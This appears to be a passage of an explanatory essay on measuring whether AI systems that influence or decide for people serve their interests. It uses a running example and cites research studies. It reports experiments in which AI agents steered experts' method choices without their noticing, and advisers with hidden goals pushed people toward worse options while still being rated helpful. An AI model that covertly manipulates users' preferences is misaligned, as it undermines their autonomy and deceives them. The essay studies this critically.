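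An AI that serves someone's initial standard can still change it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but the AI could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

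The last definition is the safest. If the AI can choose the move for Dana or do nothing, the move fails because the Dana who would have stayed scores it lower than staying. In Bob's case, too, only doing nothing passes. The rule would still allow help, such as correcting a misread salary, if every version of the person would welcome it and none would be worse off by their own standard.

Good and bad influence can also receive the same scores. Suppose the AI gets Bob to attend a choir that he dreads at first and comes to love. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would call the AI a good friend. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept an overcautious AI or make a moral judgment about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. The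 examples also assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences and how those preferences would change, so better measurement alone wouldn't remove the problem.

Kanwal and Tran use the same kind of model, but propose that developers regulate how a person's preferences change rather than look for one standard to maximize. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and say that AI influence should leave people's values coherent, well grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection. An AI that gets Dana to order a different lunch has changed much less than one that makes her stop thinking of herself as a devoted daughter. But her endorsement on reflection is a useful test only if the AI can't produce that endorsement too.

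### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial the company published in October 2026. They asked 50 analysts with experience of estimating cause and effect to work with an AI coding agent and judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

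Before making a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one of these choices, which was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the recommendation itself. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

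On the four choices of method, analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. The researchers measured the agent's influence like this:

effect of the agent's lean = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

The result was 72 percentage points. Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

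This is a serious problem for any benchmark that relies on later endorsement. Suppose a company scores its agent by how often experts stand by the options it favoured. If these analysts stood by what they chose, the agent would score about 86% whether it favoured one set of options or the opposite set. That score would show that the agent is persuasive, or that people go along with it, but almost nothing about which option suited the analysts better. The analysts' sense of ownership doesn't help, because they could feel it even when a coin toss had settled most of the analysis.

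The trial reported in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) doesn't show that the agent overturned settled preferences. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view by then. When an analyst did have a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and both options were reasonable, so they may have had little to lose by following the agent. People might resist more in decisions about their own families.

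Analysts also felt that the final recommendation was their own, and there the agent's direct influence was much smaller. Its leaning on the recommendation shifted the result by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings in the four choices of method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore truthfully say that she had made the recommendation herself, even though the agent had shaped the steps that led to it.

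An agent that isn't told to take sides may have much the same effect. When the researchers ran one, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts who used it might then end up with the same judgments, and each might regard them as her own.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which one option was meant to be clearly better than the others. In the experiment, 233 people discussed money or emotional problems with an AI adviser, and some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting one of the worse options. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of the people they advised called them helpful. For the neutral adviser, the figures were 87% for emotional problems and 98% for financial ones.

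An earlier version of the study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), found no difference between the groups' ratings of the options before the conversations, so the advisers very probably caused the shift. The decisions were hypothetical. The researchers also decided which option was best, so some participants may have had good reasons to disagree. Still, a company that looked only at helpfulness ratings would have seen a modest drop and missed a large change in people's preferences.

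### Judging by the earlier self

One fix is to judge the AI by the standard the person had before it influenced her. The AI then can't improve its score by making her easier to please. In the two-period example, its authority cost would be −2, no matter how happy Dana became in the city.

But a person's earlier self can be wrong or unwell. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his preferences at that time would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. Earlier preferences are also never free of influence. Dana's fear of change may come from her parents, and people who have had few opportunities may already have learned to want little.

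Judging the AI by the preferences Dana would have developed without it avoids holding her to the preferences she had at one moment. A randomized trial could estimate what a group's preferences would have been without the AI, but not what Dana's own would have been. The comparison will become harder to make if nearly everyone she talks to also uses an AI.

The repair also needs an earlier view, and many of the analysts may not have had one. KIberblick advises people to note which way they lean before they prompt an agent. This is easy and would make later changes visible, but a leaning written down in ten seconds may not deserve much weight against what someone thinks after an hour's work.

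### Requiring consent to the change

Dana could also decide in advance which changes she accepts. If she asks an AI to help her become less afraid of new places, and a year later she wants to move, her earlier self approved the process that changed her. Consent allows the AI to help people grow, which a strict rule against influence would prevent. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model has no direct way to express a preference about being changed, and suggest adding one.

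Consent is weak evidence if the AI has influenced it too. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how warmth, framing and gentle repetition can make a course of action feel like the user's own, and concludes that surface consent does not prove autonomy. Dana's yes would mean little if an AI had spent a month praising brave people before asking whether she would like to be braver. The analysts had agreed to work with an agent, but not to let it bias their judgment, and they couldn't have refused an influence they didn't know about.

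Even freely given consent has limits. If Paul is right, nobody can fully understand a transformative change before going through it. People also withdraw consent. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, and later told it to ignore that instruction. If it still refuses, it overrules what she wants now, but if it complies, she had no way to bind herself. She could have agreed in advance to a one-day waiting period before any change of mind took effect. That would suit fast food better than a treatment that had started to frighten her.

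### Counting only changes made through good reasons

Under the third repair, a new preference counts only if the person acquired it for good reasons. Dana's new wish to move counts if she has it because the AI showed her the correct salary, but not if she has it because the AI flattered her every time she mentioned the city.

The analysts' trial shows that this test is too easy to pass if we examine each reason separately. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its side and not to falsify data. Its arguments could all be sound, but a coin flip determined which ones the analysts heard. The analysts rarely heard why a competent colleague might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A better test is whether the person's new preference would survive the best case against it.

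Developers can check part of this by repeating the coin toss, randomly varying which option the agent favours to see whether users' preferences follow. If they do, the agent should get no credit for users' later approval. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's own assessment first, and the same experiment could test whether either reduces the 72-point effect. A small effect would be reassuring but not conclusive, because an agent could push people in the same direction whichever option it favoured, for instance by getting them to think about every decision in terms of money.

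A strict version of the test would also rule out changes that most people welcome. If Dana moves and comes to love walking to work by the river, no argument has persuaded her, and even the best argument for staying near her parents might not change her mind. The same would be true of Bob's love of the choir. To accept such changes, the test has to allow for experience as well as reasons. But an AI that can choose Dana's experiences can also use them to change what she wants. It could find her a flat by the river because she would enjoy the walk, or because people who live there rarely ask to go home.

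## How the benchmark decides whether human authority looks costly

Even if no AI changed what Dana wants, people could still disagree about whether she loses anything by deciding for herself, because they use different benchmarks. The table below gives invented scores for her three options, assuming she has read the job offer correctly and so has no mistake to correct.

| Benchmark | Staying | Moving | Retraining | Highest score | Authority cost if she stays |
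|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted choice (chance she would pick it) | 70% | 20% | 10% | Staying | 0 |
| Reported satisfaction after a year, out of 10 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.0 | Moving | +0.6 |
| Idealized preference (chance her ideal self would want it) | 25% | 30% | 45% | Retraining | +20 percentage points |
| Well-being index with equal weights | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | Moving | +0.7 |
| Well-being index with her own weights | 7.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | Staying | 0 |

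The last column compares Dana's decision to stay with the pick of an AI that always chooses the highest-scoring option. Staying scores as high as the AI's pick on predicted choice and on the index that uses her own weights. It scores lower on the other three benchmarks, where moving scores highest on reported satisfaction and the equally weighted index, and retraining scores highest on idealized preference.

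A real AI has to pick one option, and an option that improves one score can lower another. If the AI has Dana retrain because that is the option her ideal self is most likely to want, she will be 0.8 points less satisfied after a year than if she had stayed, and there is still a 55% chance that her ideal self would have wanted something else. If the AI moves her, she gains 0.6 points of satisfaction but loses 1.2 points on the index that uses her own weights.

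Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because whether Dana should have stayed still depends on which benchmarks the researcher includes. Suppose a researcher rescales each row so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages all five rows. Staying scores highest at 0.51, ahead of moving at 0.48 and retraining at 0.41. If the researcher leaves out predicted choice, on the grounds that it only repeats what Dana would do anyway, moving scores highest at 0.56 and staying comes last at 0.39.

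### Verdicts that need no evidence

When the benchmark is predicted choice, no experiment could show a positive cost, because an AI can at best match the person. Dana's cost is 0 on this benchmark because the AI correctly guessed that she would stay.

Idealized preference has the opposite problem if the AI that makes the pick also supplies the scores, because Dana's own choice can then never score higher than the AI's pick. The 20 points would measure only how strongly the AI disagrees with her.

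Either Dana or the AI can win on reported satisfaction, provided real people give the ratings. Until someone has moved and lived with the result, 7.4 is only a forecast. If the AI uses its own forecast both to choose and to judge the choice, it can't lose on this benchmark either.

When the index uses Dana's own weights, the result depends on where the weights came from. If she stated them before deciding, she could still have chosen an option that scored badly on them, perhaps out of fear. But if a researcher chose the weights to make sense of her decision to stay, the authority cost was bound to be zero. The result under corrected choice also depends partly on evidence, because corrected choice can count against Dana only if someone shows that she misunderstood her options.

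Before collecting data, researchers can check for this problem by writing down a result that would count against the AI. If the study measures satisfaction, that result could be that people randomly assigned the AI's pick later gave lower ratings than people who got their own pick. If the researchers can't think of such a result, they will not learn from the study who chooses better.

### Picks that are better by every standard

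Sometimes people don't need to agree on a benchmark. Of the two health plans that differ only in price and deductible, the more expensive one leaves an employee at least $300 a year worse off. She would pick the cheaper plan if she understood the arithmetic, and a better-informed version of herself would want her to have it. It also ranks higher on any index that gives some weight to money and treats the plans as otherwise equal. An AI that switches her still does worse if the benchmark is her predicted choice, but that would be true however bad her own plan was.

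Dana's case is closer to this than it may seem. Moving beats staying on satisfaction, on idealized preference by 30% to 25%, and on the equally weighted index. It loses on the index that uses her own weights because she puts 60% of the weight on social ties. If she split the rest evenly between income and health, moving would win on that index too once the weight on social ties fell below about 43%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much her family matters to her compared with everything else, which someone could ask her.

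When one option is better by every standard, the reason is often easy to explain. An employee who sees that she would pay $800 more to save at most $500 can switch to the AI's pick herself. So an AI often has the least need for authority when it is most clearly right. Some people will never read the explanation, though, and most of the employees in the insurance study were still in a dominated plan a year later. That is a reason to remind them, or perhaps to have the AI switch them unless they object.

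### The argument for handing over the choice

The step from "the AI would choose better" to "the AI should choose" usually depends on an argument like this:

1. The AI's pick scores higher on B than Dana's pick does.
2. B is Dana's own standard.
3. Only the quality of the picks, as measured by B, can justify having decision authority.
4. Therefore the AI should have authority over Dana's decision.

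B has to be the same benchmark in every line, and in Dana's case it is hard to find one that makes the first two lines both true. The index with her own weights is clearly her standard, but she scores higher on it than the AI unless the AI also picks staying. The AI's pick scores higher on the equally weighted index, but somebody else chose those weights. Idealized preference is her standard only if she would accept the kind of reflection behind it.

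Reported satisfaction comes closest to measuring the choice by Dana's own lights, because she would give the rating herself. On the invented figures, she would rate the AI's pick higher than her own. But she may not be trying to maximize how satisfied she feels next year, for instance if she is staying to care for her father.

The argument looks stronger than it is when the benchmark changes partway through. Suppose a company shows that its agent correctly predicts 95% of its users' purchases, says that the agent therefore knows what they want, and concludes that it would shop better than they do. The 95% measures how often the agent's predictions match what users buy, and the users themselves score 100% on that measure. To show that the agent shops better, the company would need evidence on a different benchmark, such as how many purchases people later return.

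The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much the benchmark matters. Participants preferred the Advisor, although groups gained most with the Delegate, which Zhu and colleagues call a "preference-performance misalignment". "Performance" here means the money value of the trades. Participants' freedom to reject the AI's proposals looks costly by that benchmark, but taking it away looks worse if the benchmark is which form of help they wanted.

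The experiment's main measure was also the gain of the whole group. Zhu and colleagues found that the Delegate made offers other players wanted to accept, which raised the gains of players acting without its help by 21.6%. This doesn't show that the person who handed over her turn did better by her own lights. The evidence that she gained was weaker, and the researchers call it suggestive. One of their proposals is a Delegate that acts unless the user vetoes the move within a set time, which might preserve much of the gain while leaving the final decision to the user.

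The claim that only the quality of the picks matters is also doubtful. A neighbour who would spend Dana's salary more wisely than she does still has no right to spend it, because it is her money and she will have to live with what it buys. Ownership and control could reasonably be counted in B, since people care about them, but researchers would then have to measure them before saying that the AI's pick scores higher. Including more in B makes it easier to accept that nothing else matters, but harder to show that the AI chooses better.

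### Does the chooser still know best?

John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly on the grounds that people know their own circumstances better than any outsider. Sunstein (2026) revisits this argument in *Liberal AI* while making a new case for his choice engines. He thinks they could help people overcome missing information and biases while respecting their autonomy and dignity. The law might authorize such engines, or even require them. As Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* summarizes the reasoning, AI weakens the old defence of free choice because it may know more than the chooser about her biases and what she will want next year.

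Sunstein doesn't conclude that AI should decide. Even if AI has weakened one argument for letting people choose, it doesn't follow that anyone else should choose for them. As in his earlier work on choice engines, he wants people to remain free to choose, even when their choices harm their future selves or other people. He also calls for legal safeguards against engines that deceive or manipulate their users.

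AI has probably weakened that argument more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Mill worried that outsiders would apply general presumptions to individual cases that didn't fit them. An AI can know more than most employees about how deductibles work. But when researchers asked GPT-5.4 which of two lives a person would prefer, it did well because it knew what Americans generally prefer, and details about the individual barely helped. Those are still general presumptions, if very good ones, and they would be wrong for Dana if she cared about her family more than most people do.

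The Cosmos Institute, which promotes the use of AI for human flourishing, objects that Mill had a second argument, which doesn't depend on who knows more. He thought that people develop judgment by choosing, as muscles grow with use. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on a car may get a better car without having weighed what she wanted from it. One such purchase hardly matters, but after a decade of them she might no longer have the judgment to know when to reject the advice, even though she would still be free to do so.

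The essay makes a similar point in discussing Hayek. Some important knowledge doesn't exist until people act, so an AI can't collect it in advance. Dana may find out how much she minds being far from her parents only when she has to answer the job offer. The Cosmos Institute also asks who decides what counts as a bias. If the engine does, it sets the standard for judging both its own advice and her choices.

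If deferring to an AI weakens people's judgment, authority cost could become misleading. Suppose Dana's own picks would average 6 out of 10 and the AI's 7, so the authority cost is 1. After she lets the AI decide for five years, her unaided picks would average only 5. The authority cost has risen to 2, which looks like a stronger reason to let the AI decide, even though letting it decide caused the increase. Researchers could detect this by asking some users to choose unaided from time to time and comparing their choices with those of similar people who had never delegated.

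So far there is little direct evidence that this happens with personal choices. The Cosmos Institute cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on later exams without it. The students were learning a skill they would need in the exam. Dana may decide only once or twice in her life whether to leave her family, so she will get little practice with or without an AI. The worry seems more serious for decisions people make often, such as how to spend a monthly budget. Some engines might even improve people's judgment. A buyer who keeps seeing fuel costs, for instance, might learn to consider them herself.

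### A model of when to delegate

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out mathematically when a person should let an AI decide. This depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its "reach", meaning the options and problems it can access. People already delegate to advisers whose interests differ from theirs, such as fund managers who charge high fees, because the advisers' skill can be worth the price.

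The conditions are very demanding if Dana is to let the AI make every possible decision. Suppose first that it shares her values completely. She should then delegate everything only if she has "total trust" in its beliefs:

E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Dana must trust the AI more than almost anyone would trust a human adviser. Whenever she learns that the AI expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If she learns that the AI expects her to earn at least $80,000 in the city, for example, she must expect that too. If its values may differ from hers, she must also be willing to adopt its ranking of any two options once she learns what it believes and values.

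Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires less. In an example adapted from the paper, a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Dana can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average, so without help she always opens it. An AI has the advantage of learning one of the values that is not in the box, but it also has its own interests. When the box is opened, half the time the AI gets 4 more than Dana does, and half the time it gets 3 less, so it is sometimes too eager to open it and sometimes too cautious.

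| Who decides | Dana's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Dana, without help | 2.00 |
| The AI, with its own interests | 1.92 |
| An AI that shares her interests | 2.33 |
| Dana, after the AI tells her what it learned | 2.33 |

The AI knows more than Dana, but she should still keep the decision, because its different interests would hurt her slightly more than its knowledge would help her. Herrmann and colleagues compare delegating with deciding alone. The last row adds a third option, taking the AI's advice, which would give Dana the benefit of its knowledge without the harm from its different interests. This works only if the AI is honest and she uses the information well. People don't always use it well, as shown by the traders who overrode good proposals from their Advisor.

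Delegating to an AI can be worthwhile even if it is no wiser than the person, because it may reach options the person can't. In another of the paper's examples, two people have the same beliefs and values, but one can open three boxes and the other can open those three plus two more that always pay. If each faces their own boxes equally often, the first earns about 0.67 per box on average and the second earns 1.9. The first would gain by delegating even if the second charged a fee of 1 per box. But if the second could show her the extra boxes, she could open them herself. Similarly, if an AI finds jobs Dana would have missed, she has a reason to let it search, but not necessarily to let it accept one for her. Its reach is a reason to let it decide only when an option would disappear before she could respond.

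The model gives Dana a single utility function, a scale that assigns a value to every outcome, so someone must choose the benchmark B before calculating anything. If the scale measures satisfaction after a year, an AI that moves her scores higher than leaving the decision to her. If it uses her own weights, leaving it to her scores higher unless the AI would also have her stay. In the model, Dana can be unsure about the AI's values but not about which benchmark should measure her own. She could give each benchmark a probability, but she would then have to say how many points of satisfaction are worth a 20-point difference in what her ideal self would probably want, which brings back the problem of averaging the rows.

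### The outcome and the way it came about

In all these calculations, an option has the same score whoever picks it. But Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Suppose Dana stays because either she turned the job down or an AI turned it down for her. Her pay, her home and her lunches with her parents are the same in both cases. The two cases are equally good if we describe only the outcome, but if we include how it came about, she may strongly prefer to have made the decision herself.

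To allow for this, the formula for authority cost has to include the chooser:

authority cost = E[B(AI's pick, chosen by the AI) − B(person's pick, chosen by the person)]

In the original formula, the authority cost is always zero when Dana and the AI pick the same option. Here it may be positive or negative even then, because she may care who decided.

Sen also points out that people may have to choose before they have made up their minds. If the job offer expires on Friday while Dana is still undecided, she stays by default, without having concluded that staying was better. An AI that learned from her behaviour might record a preference she never formed.

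### What people give up to keep control

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), Bartling, Fehr and Herz tried to measure how much people value deciding for its own sake. In their experiment, one participant, the principal, could keep control of a project or let another participant, the agent, run it. Whoever was in charge chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and decided how much costly effort to put in, which set the chance of success.

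A principal who keeps control may simply distrust the agent or dislike risk. To rule out such explanations, Bartling and colleagues asked each principal to name the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up control. At exactly that level, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive to her. Each amounts to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. The researchers later showed her the same gambles without mentioning the project, and found out how much money she considered each one worth. They reasoned that, at the point of indifference:

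value of the gamble under her control + value of having control = value of the gamble under delegation

If control were worth nothing in itself, the two gambles would have the same value. On average, principals valued the gamble under delegation 16.7% more. At that average, someone whose own gamble was worth $10 would have given up control only for one worth about $11.67. Most participants valued control to some degree, and more so when the stakes were higher.

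They also valued it more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, so making an AI share Dana's aims might do little to reduce her wish to decide for herself. But the agents in this experiment were people, and some principals may have disliked being subject to another person's decision more than they would dislike being subject to a machine's.

People's attitudes to AI agents suggest that the value of control varies between activities. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 American adults considered tasks from nine areas of life. They were more willing to automate travel and communication than health, mental health or professional work. People who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. Concern about privacy didn't predict how much automation they wanted once the researchers accounted for other factors. For some activities, a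 better result from an AI may not make up for what people lose by not doing the activity themselves.

### When people would rather not have chosen

Choosing can also be unpleasant. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) discusses a woman who has to divide some money with a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel guilty if she didn't, but she secretly wishes someone would give her all of it without asking. Letting her hand the decision to someone who is sure to favour her wouldn't help, because she would feel guilty about that too.

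Her choices can't reveal this wish, however many of them an AI observes. Let U(X, x) be how much she values picking option x from the set of options X. Now add any amount W(X) that depends only on the set, such as the discomfort of having to decide at all:

U(X, x) + W(X)

W(X) is the same for every option in the set, so it never changes which one she picks. Two people could therefore make identical choices in every situation even if one loves deciding and the other hates it.

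To get around this, Bernheim and colleagues combined people's choices with reports of their feelings. In an online experiment, 2,365 people faced ways of dividing a few dollars with a partner, such as $2 each or $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. Sometimes they chose and sometimes a computer did, and they rated each outcome on guilt, pride, fairness, happiness and other feelings. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered, then expressed the results in dollars.

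People were better off when the computer picked a division than when they picked the same one themselves. The difference was worth $0.37 for the more equal of the two divisions and $1.03 for the less equal one. An AI that copied people's choices would therefore be too generous for them, because people share partly to avoid feeling guilty. If it judged by how people felt when they chose for themselves, it would overstate the number who were better off with the more equal division by between 7% and just over 15%, depending on the sums. This is another problem for predicted choice, since an AI could predict someone's choice perfectly and still give her something she wanted only because she was the one choosing.

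When the computer also showed the option it had rejected, the benefit of not having chosen fell to $0.17 for the more equal divisions, an amount that could be due to chance. For the less equal ones, it was still $0.76. An AI that explains what it turned down on Dana's behalf might likewise bring back some of the burden of choosing.

These results may be compatible with the finding that people give up money to keep control. One explanation for the difference is that sharing money with a stranger makes people feel guilty, while running a project doesn't. Bernheim and colleagues also question what experiments like Bartling's can measure, because choosing whether to give up control is itself a decision that people have feelings about. A person might feel uneasy about handing over a decision and yet have been happier if she had never faced it.

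In other situations, people feel better off when they choose for themselves. Bernheim and colleagues asked roughly 480 people to consider a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early, which would help them leave the money alone. Of these, 44.0% thought the penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3% thought so if the government imposed it. Dana might similarly welcome an AI she had set up to manage her savings but resent an identical one her employer had assigned to her.

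Many people also avoid decisions they know they should spend more time on. In another of the surveys, almost 80% of respondents thought they would be better off financially if they spent more time planning. Nearly half of those explained that planning was too complicated, overwhelmed them or caused feelings such as stress. Such people might be glad for an AI to take over some of it. The method behind the dollar figures assumes that only feelings matter, so if Dana wants to make her own decisions even when doing so makes her feel no better, the method would not count that.

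### What choosing is worth to Dana

Suppose the satisfaction scores of 6.8 for staying and 7.4 for moving measure only her life in each place, and that making the decision herself adds 0.6 to either score.

| | The AI decides | Dana decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Moving | 7.4 | 8.0 |

If Dana would stay and the AI would move her, both results now score 7.4, so the authority cost falls from 0.6 to zero. If choosing were worth more than 0.6 to her, the authority cost would be negative. But if she found the decision a burden that lowered her satisfaction by 0.3, the authority cost would rise to 0.9.

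Researchers must avoid double-counting the value of choosing for oneself. If Dana decides for herself and rates her life a year later, her rating may already include that value. If it does, they should compare her rating with one from a person for whom the AI decided, without adding anything for her having chosen.

Dana gets the extra 0.6 for making the decision herself whichever option she chooses, so it can't excuse a bad choice or make staying as good as moving. If she listened to the AI and then decided to move, she would score 8.0, which is 0.6 more than if she decided to stay. The value of choosing therefore weakens the case for taking the decision away from her, but not the case for advising her to move.

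The same reasoning applies to the employee with the dominated health plan. She may enjoy choosing her own insurance, but she would still have that enjoyment if she chose the cheaper plan. The benefit of choosing is also too small to offset a large loss. If gambling away her savings would lower Dana's satisfaction by four points, an extra 0.6 for having made the decision herself would make up for little of that.

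The 0.6 figure still needs evidence, because it exactly cancels the authority cost, which is suspiciously convenient. Researchers could estimate it from decisions where the person and the AI independently pick the same option. They would toss a coin to determine whose decision takes effect, tell the person the result, and ask for a rating some months later. Everyone would get the option they had picked, so any average difference in ratings would come from who made the decision. The estimate might understate what choosing is worth to people who disagree with the AI, since losing control probably bothers them more when they don't get what they wanted.
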